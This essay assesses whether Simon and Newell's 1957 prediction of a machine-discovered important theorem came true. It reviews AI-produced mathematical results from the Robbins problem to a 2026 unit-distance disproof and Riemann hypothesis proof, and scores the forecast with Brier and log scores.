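On the lenient reading, language models had met the condition "discovered" by 20 November 2025, when the paper with the tree inequality appeared. People asked the question and checked the answer, but GPT-5 produced the idea and wrote the proof. The result on Nesterov's method came a month earlier but is weaker evidence, because Jang and Ryu did so much of the selecting. EQP had reached this standard, or come close, in 1996. GPT-5, however, was a general-purpose product that people could question in ordinary English, and within a few months it contributed decisive ideas in optimization, number theory and graph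 theory.

Solutions to Erdős problems can never satisfy the strict reading, because Erdős thought of the questions. Among the 2025 results, the one on the growing network comes closest. People asked whether w could be recovered, but GPT-5 itself stated the theorem about points with one link and found both the formula and the outline of the proof. Still, the theorem was a step towards answering someone else's question. McCune's single axioms for groups, which a program both generated and proved in the 1990s, arguably come closer.

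Some mathematicians wanted a stricter test. The Birch Test, which Yang-Hui He (2025) describes in *Mathematics*, requires a discovery to be automatic, meaningful to human experts and significant to the field. "Automatic" means that people do not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. In November 2025, Yang-Hui He judged that a few results had come close to passing but that none had passed. At the end of that year, people were still supplying nearly all the questions that machines answered, and he thought AI was still far from finding new problems, proving the answers and judging their significance in one automatic process.

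## An important theorem: from the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

The tree inequality that GPT-5 proved in November 2025 was new, and the model supplied both the idea and the proof. It fell short of the forecast only because it missed the deadline and was not important. Mathematicians have no agreed measure of importance, but three tests cover most of what they mean by it: whether the problem was prominent before it was solved, whether experts value the answer, and whether other mathematics follows from it. Prominence is the most useful test for scoring a forecast, because mathematicians judged the problem before any machine was involved. Experts' praise may partly reflect initial excitement, and consequences can take years to appear.

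None of the best results of 2023 to 2025 passes all three tests. FunSearch worked on a famous problem, but its cap set of 512 vectors only raised the record in one dimension. Three years later, Lu used those vectors as the starting point for a bound on the growth rate. AlphaEvolve's extra sphere in dimension 11 is a similarly small step. AlphaProof's Olympiad theorems fail all three tests. The result on the convergence of Nesterov's method comes closest, since engineers use the method widely and several specialists had tried to settle the question, but it mattered mainly within optimization. Few people had been interested in the tree inequality before GPT-5 proved it.

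### The conjecture and the grid

In May 2026 a machine settled a question that easily passes the first test. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Erdős asked this in 1946, returned to it many times and eventually offered $500 for the answer. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard handbook that calls it possibly the best known problem in combinatorial geometry. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in that field had thought about it.

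A row of n points, each 1 from the next, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and every pair involves two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer, slanting distance became the unit. From any grid point, eight others lie one step along one axis and two along the other, at a distance of √5 steps. If √5 steps equal 1, a grid large enough for its edges not to matter has about 4n pairs. If √65 steps equal 1, each point has 16 partners, which gives about 8n pairs, and if √1105 steps equal 1, it has 32, which gives about 16n.

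These numbers work because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and all three primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of partners. But the primes get larger, so each doubling needs a much bigger grid. The best grid gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly.

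Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any positive ε, the maximum is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He could prove only an upper bound of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

### Changing the number system

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large values of n for which n points can be arranged in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1.

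Each point can be written as a complex number, so the grid consists of the Gaussian integers, a + bi with a and b whole, and two points are 1 apart when their difference has size 1. Here 5 is no longer prime, because it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². The primes 13 and 17 split in the same way, and multiplying the resulting numbers together in different combinations gives many more differences of size 1. But the denominators multiply too, so the grid has to be finer and contain more points, which is why Erdős's grid gains so slowly.

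The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is an enlargement of the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how much larger it is. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, compared with only one pair in the Gaussian integers. If each pair allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations, all with the same denominator.

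Some of these combinations are lost, because in most number fields a product of factors need not correspond to an actual number. The numbers also become sparser as the degree rises. In a typical sequence of fields, these losses would outweigh the gain. But in 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences, called class field towers, in which the losses grow no faster than some constant to the power f, so the gain outweighs them when k is large enough.

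A number in one of these fields has f complex coordinates. The construction takes all the numbers with the chosen denominator whose coordinates stay below a fixed size, then keeps one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. The fields are of a special type in which a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so the unit differences survive this step. Suppose there are n = c^f points and each has on average t^f partners at distance 1, with t greater than 1. Then

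t^f = n^δ, where δ = log t / log c.

The number of partners is therefore a fixed power of n, unlike in Erdős's grid. The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 0.014.

### How the model found it, and who checked it

According to OpenAI, the model was a new general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics and no surrounding program to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems when it produced the proof in a single attempt. People then used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to improve the exposition. Nobody told the model whether to prove or disprove the conjecture, which most experts believed. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the model's written reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample.

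Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt to check the number theory, and he was soon convinced. Litt and eight other mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom, Gowers and Sawin, then wrote a shorter proof of a few pages. People could read the proof, so acceptance of the result did not depend on Lean.

In the comments that Alon and colleagues attached to the proof, Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Litt called it the first result from an AI working autonomously that excited him in itself and not just as a sign of things to come. Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. He had once looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree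 grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work.

The praise came both from specialists and from people further from the problem. But the problem, though famous in combinatorial geometry, was not known everywhere in mathematics. Neither Shankar nor Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, had heard of it before OpenAI solved it.

### Objections to the unit distance result

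One complaint is that the model used known tools. Class field towers were more than sixty years old, and number theorists had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split as the proof requires. Wood thinks the same nine people, assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's proof, but she adds that nobody had any reason to assemble them. Gowers suspects that a short list of hints would have led an expert to the proof, but the first hint on his list is to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him.

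Using a sequence of number fields was a bigger step than it looks in hindsight. Sawin points out that any one number field, used in the obvious way, gives only Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Most theorems proved by humans also rely on known tools, and the 1957 forecast does not require new ones.

A second complaint, that a counterexample teaches less than a proof, is stronger. Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that a machine had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the machine had disproved it, since a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Bloom was also less impressed once he knew that the result was a counterexample. He gave only "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. Sawin tried to extend the method to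 two neighbouring problems and met serious obstacles in both. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) appeared within the month, so the result did lead to some further mathematics, but it does worse on this test than on the other two.

Sceptics could also point out that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and now OpenAI's model had all found examples, which one can imagine a computer doing by trying many things until it gets lucky. The Nesterov and tree results were general statements, but they were much smaller results. In May 2026 it was reasonable to suspect that machines were good at one style of problem and that famous conjectures needing a general proof would remain unproved.

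### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The next major result did not settle that doubt. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows. The company also formalized the whole result in Lean.

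This too was an example, since one flow that breaks down is enough to answer the question. It weakens the idea that examples cannot be important, because the Clay Institute had decided in 2000 that such an example would earn the prize.

Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had made on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports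 that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own on 20 November.

The dispute affects only the condition "discovered", since the theorem is new, proved and important either way. If Buckmaster is right, the decisive idea may have come from people, as EQP's groundwork came from Winker.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these other points have real part 1/2. If they do, the primes are as evenly spread as they can be. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to a million is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 129.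 The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to any number never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which for a million is 1,000.

In August 2026 Claude proved a partial result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with the generalized version for a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, but no paper.

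Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's library, a statement experts had vetted long before. Several independently written proof checkers had accepted every step, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check on university computers in Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check.

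*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) is a written version of some 700 pages, based on Sernau's arrangement and drafted by Liu with help from AI. Its introduction outlines the argument. Let R measure how far a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x exceeds its expected value. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make R much larger than 1/√x for some large values of x, so it is enough to prove that this never happens.

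To do so, the proof estimates the size of one enormous determinant (a single number calculated from a square table of numbers) in two ways. The first estimate puts the logarithm of the determinant at no more than

n(A − mR + L),

where n is roughly the size of the table, A is the main term, L is an error and m is the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts. The second gives a lower limit close to nA. It rests on a far-reaching version of the fact that a whole number other than zero has size at least 1. Comparing the two limits cancels the main terms and leaves mR smaller than the combined errors. Suitably scaled, those errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of x. The chain has about √x links, so R can be at most slightly larger than 1/√x. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with real part below 1/2.

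The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly passes all three tests of importance. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Those that relied on no other unproved assumption became theorems on 20 November. By 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom Math had each released a preprint that uses the same strategy to extend the result to a wider class of functions. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics.

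The proof also shows that machines can find more than examples, because the hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros and no example could establish it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces remarks in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point. He says that until then one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had been naming this one in advance for decades.

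The complaint about known tools can still be made about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it has little to do with the theorem's importance. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. It may still contain a new connection. But even if every tool in it turns out to be old, hardly anyone would conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is unimportant.

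### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge chose the problem and the general strategy. He wanted to adapt a method of Stepanov's that had been used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points, a property with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge set out to combine two different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them itself new, and steered Claude towards a similar setting.

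From there the credit shifts to Claude. Their work on the simple setting led them to try chains of theta lifts, in which each link stands for one more repetition. Claude proposed using √x links, which produces the exponent 1/2. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he has little mastery of the higher branches of the theory that the proof relies on. Maier dates the project from 6 October to 16 November. Nobody could type 17 million lines of Lean in six weeks, so Claude must have written nearly all of it.

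People disagree about how to describe Alpöge's part. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) first compared him to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement.

The lenient reading of "discovered" depends on who supplied the decisive idea. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude supplied at least one idea that the proof needs and Alpöge supplied another, so they share the credit. OpenAI's researchers gave their model the unit distance problem, and it produced the argument. The unit distance proof therefore ranks higher for autonomy, although the Riemann hypothesis is a much more important theorem.

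### A theorem that nobody yet understands

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody, including him, could explain it from end to end. He wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was not fit to publish. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

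Readable accounts have started to appear. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out the key arithmetic estimate. Only Liu's 700-page account is meant to be complete without relying on Lean. There is demand for such accounts. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

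Some critics think such a theorem should not count yet. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share, follow and gain insight from, and by that definition Alpöge had not released one.

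Persiflage replies that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Mathematics had been moving away from that time for decades. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, points to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, which no referee read as a whole. He also recalls that referees of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, said they were 99 per cent certain and gave up trying to confirm the rest, until a computer check settled the matter. These precedents are helpful but imperfect, because somebody had understood each part of the classification, whereas large parts of the Riemann proof had no human reader.

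De Toffoli and Duede's definition is awkward for scoring the 1957 forecast because it makes the date of the machine's achievement depend on how fast people read. If Liu's account holds up and people absorb it, Alpöge's code will become a proof without being changed. Simon and Newell, by contrast, called the Logic Theorist's output a proof because every step followed from the axioms by a fixed rule, and the Lean code meets that standard.

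The objection is stronger against the claim that the theorem is important. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly for the new ideas it would bring, and Williams thinks the proof is still too long and too rough to tell whether it does. But the forecast was of an important theorem, and this one is important because of what depends on it, even if the proof turns out to bring no new ideas.

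### The first result to meet the conditions

The unit distance result of 20 May 2026 has the best claim to be the first to meet every condition except the deadline, if "discovered" is read leniently. The theorem was new. The model found the decisive idea and wrote the whole proof, and nine mathematicians worked through the argument. The problem had been prominent for eighty years, and qualified judges thought the answer worthy of the best journals. Experts understood the proof within weeks, so the objection about lack of understanding does not apply.

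Someone who prefers another answer has to accept certain things:

| First result | Date | What its supporter must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The Robbins problem | 1996 | The theorem was important enough, and Winker's groundwork still left the proof to EQP |
| FunSearch's cap set | December 2023 | A record in one dimension of a famous problem is an important theorem |
| The tree inequality | November 2025 | The interest of a few specialists is enough |
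| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | A problem must be famous well beyond its own field, and the model did not get its method from Buckmaster |
| The Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Examples and counterexamples do not count, and Claude's share of the work was large enough |
| None so far | – | The machine must also think of the statement, or people must understand the proof and no counterexample is important enough |

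The case for 1996 is the most serious of the earlier ones, because Colton himself called the Robbins theorem important. But the theorem had few consequences. EQP proved that Robbins algebras are the same as Boolean algebras, which mathematicians already knew well, so it gave them little new to study. The theorem also mattered to fewer people than the unit distance problem did.

Those who think the forecast is still unfulfilled can cite the strict reading of "discovered". Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years before Claude helped to prove it. The unit distance result comes somewhat closer to the strict reading, since the model disproved a conjecture by Erdős that nearly everyone believed. But Erdős had asked the question and offered a prize for an answer either way, and Tsimerman had already looked for a counterexample.

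## Within ten years: how late the forecast was

The 1957 forecast expired on 14 November 1967. The unit distance result, which has the best claim to be the first to meet the other conditions, came about 58 and a half years later, on 20 May 2026. Readers who interpret those conditions differently will choose another result and calculate a different delay.

| First result to count | Reading that selects it | Fulfilment date | Waiting time from the speech | Lag behind the deadline |
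|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Robbins problem | Lenient on "important" and perhaps on "proved" | October 1996 | 38.9 years | 28.9 years |
| FunSearch's cap set | A record in one dimension is important enough | December 2023 | 66.1 years | 56.1 years |
| The unit distance problem | Lenient on "discovered", strict on "important" | May 2026 | 68.5 years | 58.5 years |
| The Riemann hypothesis | The same, but counterexamples do not count | November 2026 | 69.0 years | 59.0 years |

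The choice among the last three changes the waiting time by less than 5 per cent, but choosing the Robbins problem shortens it by almost thirty years. If the machine must also come up with the theorem's statement, the wait has passed 69 years and is not over.

### The deadline

By November 1967 no computer had proved a new theorem that mathematicians thought important. Wang's programs had proved hundreds of theorems of logic by 1960, all of them already known. In the mid-1960s an interactive program called SAM helped its users settle an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, but few people would call the result important.

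A later success cannot undo this failure, because the deadline was part of what Simon and Newell predicted. Without it, their forecast adds little to Boehm's remark that a computer would "someday" prove a brand-new theorem. Bets with deadlines work the same way. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, and losing 4–0 to the program Deep Thought in 1989 did not change that result.

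Some people in the field did not consider the forecast defeated in 1967. Two months after the deadline, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) defended Simon against Dreyfus, a philosopher who also worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus had written that AI research was stagnating after some early successes, and that machines would not get far beyond what they could already do. He had also accused Simon of misleading claims. Papert called the charges against Simon unfounded, denied that research was stagnating, and enjoyed pointing out that a chess program had recently beaten Dreyfus.

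Papert's best argument was about the size of computers. If the programs of the 1960s failed because their tasks were too big for the machines, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still succeed. Yet Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert's argument is a good reason to score "not by 1967" separately from "never", but it does not make the 1957 forecast correct, because that forecast was about the machines of the next ten years.

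### Simon's claim that the theorem arrived on time

Simon thought that the mathematical prediction had come true on time. In *OMNI INTERVIEW* (June 1994), Stewart asked him about the rosy predictions of AI researchers. Simon went through his four from 1957 and said that all except the one about chess "actually took place in the following ten years".

He named no theorem. He also remembered the prediction as being that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", which leaves out "new" and "discover". Without those words, a machine proof of an old theorem might be enough. The Logic Theorist had been producing such proofs for more than a year when Simon gave the speech, so the only remaining question would be whether a theorem from an early chapter of *Principia* is significant.

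Simon relaxed the prediction about music in the same way. In 1957 he had said that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. By 1994 his evidence was that several professional musicians had found computer-composed pieces aesthetically interesting when he played them recordings without saying what they were. But in the 1957 speech, as excerpted by Conversable Economist, he mentioned a "competent judge" who had already found the ILLIAC computer's music aesthetically interesting. By the 1994 standard, the music prediction had more or less come true before Simon made it. For the prediction about psychology, he conceded only that "we could quibble about the word *most*".

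Simon was no less satisfied four years later. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon gave the reference and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again, for the same reasons, if he were in an equivalent position. "Some people never seem to learn," he wrote, and it is hard to tell how far he was joking.

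Others who wrote about Simon were less sure. The New York Times said in its 2001 obituary that his enthusiasm in 1957 seemed to have run too far ahead of what was realistic. The writer Pamela McCorduck knew him well and had interviewed him in the 1970s for a history of AI. In This Could Be Important's *Herbert Simon*, she writes that she found his explanation of why the four predictions had not come true soon "not entirely convincing". She also recalls that in 1965, with two years of the original ten left, Simon made the bolder claim that within twenty years machines would do any job a human could do.

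### The chess prediction

Chess was the only miss Simon admitted. He told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four", and that it would take 40 years, not 10, for a computer to become world champion. No computer had yet beaten the champion in a full match, so this was a new forecast, for about 1997, and it was almost exactly right. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, in a match that *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) discusses. The win came 39.5 years after the original forecast and 29.5 years after its ten-year deadline.

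Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon on chess, wrote in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon felt vindicated and was quick to point out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error. That comparison mixes two measures, because 10 years was the predicted wait and 30 years is how late the forecast was. The actual wait was about 40 years, as Simon had said in 1994.

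A chess match is easier to score than a theorem because nobody has to decide whether winning is important. Even so, people disagreed about whether the chess prediction had come true. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued in an online discussion that October that Deep Blue's makers had designed it specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The match was also not for the title, and Simon had said "champion". A stricter judge could date the prediction's success to 2006, 49 years after Simon made it, when a program running on an ordinary commercial computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

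On either date, chess came long before the unit distance result, which took nearly seven times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. Chess took about four times as long. The two predictions were almost equally late only if the Robbins theorem counts, since it was proved seven months before Deep Blue's win.

Simon gave two explanations for the delay in chess. He told Stewart that he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. He called this his "alibi". The other explanation appears in an imaginary interview that *Astrobiology Magazine* put together from his earlier statements and that Vox (2003), in *Article*, reposted on a chess forum. There Simon blames the computers of the 1950s for being too slow. Midway through a game, a player usually has 30 or 40 possible moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions,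 two moves each to a million, and three to a billion.

These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the machines were too slow, a larger effort would not have produced a champion by 1967. Speed seems the better explanation. Mac Hack, the program that beat Dreyfus, examined about 10 positions a second, and at the end of 1968 it played about as well as an average American tournament player. By Simon and Munakata's figures, Deep Blue examined some 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. Mac Hack would have needed 57 years to examine that many. Simon and Munakata thought that better chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement in its final year, but a program with that knowledge could not have beaten Kasparov at Mac Hack's speed.

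The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote afterwards that the defeat had been inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007. People who think a result is inevitable can still be badly wrong about its date, as Simon was in 1957.

Lack of effort, which Colton complained about in 2002, may explain more of the delay in mathematics. But the systems that succeeded in the 2020s also needed enormous amounts of computing, which more effort could not have supplied in 1967.

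### A score for the deadline

Simon said he was "willing to make" the predictions and that each event "will" happen within ten years, but he did not give the probability that scoring a forecast requires.

Simon may have been less confident than he sounded. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer who later studied at Carnegie Mellon, laughed when he saw the chess prediction, because he had read about the program behind it and knew how weakly it played. In a reminiscence reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner says Simon always defended the prediction by arguing that science needs such statements to galvanise a field towards its goals. Someone speaking to inspire may say "will" when he thinks "might". But Simon told Rapaport that the predictions were successful futurology, which suggests he wanted them judged as forecasts. It is reasonable to read a plain "will" as a probability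 of 90 per cent, but that figure is an assumption.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. For a forecast of 90 per cent and an event that did not happen by the deadline, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Somebody who had tossed a coin and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Complete certainty would have scored 1.

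If Simon gave 90 per cent to each of his four predictions and all four failed, his average is also 0.81. On his own count, with three successes and one failure, it falls to

(3 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21.

That is a respectable result for four bold predictions, and it depends entirely on the wording he used in 1994.

The Brier score for a single deadline ignores what happens afterwards. Simon and Newell would have scored 0.81 whether the theorem had turned up in December 1967 or never. Which forecaster scores better can also depend on the deadline chosen. A sceptic in 1957 might have given a 99 per cent chance that no computer would ever produce such a theorem, and spread the other 1 per cent over future dates at a constant rate, so that half of it fell within the first 50 years. The sceptic's probability for the first ten years would then be about 0.13 per cent, giving an almost perfect Brier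 score of 0.000002 at the 1967 deadline.

If the same people had been asked in 1957 whether it would happen by the end of 2026, the sceptic would have given a probability of 0.6 per cent and scored 0.99, almost the worst possible. Anyone who was 90 per cent sure of success by 1967 must have been at least as sure of success by 2026, and so would have scored 0.01 or better.

### Scoring every date at once

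Scoring the probability that each forecaster gave to the actual date of the event avoids this problem. Any exact date has a tiny probability, so the calculation uses a density, which is the probability per year around that date. The log score is the natural logarithm of the density. All the scores here are negative, and the one closest to zero is best.

Simon and Newell said nothing about the years after 1967, the tail of their forecast. Calculating a density for them requires guessing what they would have said, and two simple guesses give very different results.

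One is that the chance of success stays the same every year. If there is a 90 per cent chance of success in the first ten years, there is a 10 per cent chance of still waiting at the end of them. Every further decade divides that chance by ten again, to 1 per cent after 20 years and 0.1 per cent after 30. After t years it is 10^(−t/10), and for the unit distance result this gives

10^(−6.85) ≈ 0.00000014,

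or about 1 in 7 million. Even the delay in chess would have had a chance of only about 1 in 9,000.

The other guess has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very long wait shrinks slowly. Let the probability of still waiting after t years be

1 / (1 + 0.9t).

This also gives 10 per cent after ten years, so in 1957 the two forecasters would have said the same thing about the deadline. But after 68.5 years it gives 1/62.65, about 1.6 per cent.

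The two forecasters would have learned different things from failure. In November 1967, the constant-rate forecaster would have given a 90 per cent chance of success in the next ten years, and would have said the same in 1977 and 1987. The heavy-tailed forecaster would have taken ten years without success as a sign that the problem was harder than it looked, and would have given only a 47 per cent chance for the next ten.

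The densities after 68.5 years follow from these curves:

- constant rate: (ln 10 / 10) × 10^(−6.85) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per year
- heavy tail: 0.9 / 62.65² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year
- sceptic: 0.01 × (ln 2 / 50) × 2^(−68.5/50) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

| Forecaster | Chance of success within ten years | Chance of waiting more than 68.5 years | Density at the event, per year | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
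| Heavy tail | 90% | 1.6% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | −8.4 |
| Sceptic | 0.13% | 99.4% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | −9.8 |
| Constant rate | 90% | 1 in 7 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | −17.2 |

The heavy-tailed forecaster gave the actual date about four times the density that the sceptic gave it. The sceptic, though almost certain that the theorem would never come, gave that date about 1,600 times the density that the constant-rate forecaster gave it. The best and worst forecasters in the table agreed about 1967, so the ranking depends on how they spread probability over later dates, which Simon and Newell never specified.

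Simon might have chosen the heavy tail. In the 1990s he measured his error on chess as a factor, and thought a factor of four small. Someone who thinks that way about ten-year forecasts should put a fair amount of probability on forty years, as the heavy tail does and the constant rate does not. But by then Simon already knew that chess was taking about forty years, so his remark is weak evidence of what he believed in 1957.

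The particular heavy tail in the table is also hard to believe as a description of anyone's opinion in 1957. It gives a 47 per cent chance of success in the first year and reaches 50 per cent before the end of 1958. Nothing in the speech suggests that Simon expected an important theorem by the following Christmas. More plausible curves can keep the 90 per cent chance by year ten while moving the middle of the forecast later:

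| Chance of still waiting after t years | Year by which success is as likely as not | Density after 68.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + 0.9t) | 1.1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 / (1 + 0.09t²) | 3.3 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 / (1 + 0.009t³) | 4.8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second of these still does slightly better than the sceptic. The third does worse than the sceptic by a factor of more than three, although it is perhaps the closest to what Simon seems to have meant.

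The sceptic's score is just as easy to change. Suppose the sceptic had given "never" 95 per cent instead of 99 and spread the other 5 per cent in the same way. The density at the event would be five times as high, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the sceptic would beat every other forecaster here, including the optimists, even though a theorem did eventually arrive.

The choice of date affects the size of the gaps more than the order. If the Robbins theorem counts as the first fulfilment, the densities are about 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the heavy tail in the first table, 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the original sceptic and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the constant rate. The order is the same, but the sceptic's lead over the constant-rate forecaster shrinks from a factor of 1,600 to less than three. For any date before early 1992, the constant-rate forecaster would have been ahead.

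If the forecast is still unfulfilled because the machine must also think of the statement, there is no date to score. The comparison then uses each forecaster's probability of a wait of more than 69 years, which is 99.4 per cent for the sceptic, 1.6 per cent for the heavy tail and about 1 in 8 million for the constant rate.

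## Whether the forecast foresaw the right kind of machine

In Pittsburgh, Simon predicted a machine-made theorem and described the kind of program that made him expect one. His sentence about the theorem names no method, but he introduced all four predictions with the words "on the basis of these developments", and most of the developments he had just listed were programs for heuristic problem solving. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon says that he and Newell had the elements of a theory of such problem solving. They thought they could use it to explain how people solve problems and to make computers solve them in the same way.

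The speech therefore predicts an event and what would cause it, and the second prediction can be wrong even if the first is right.

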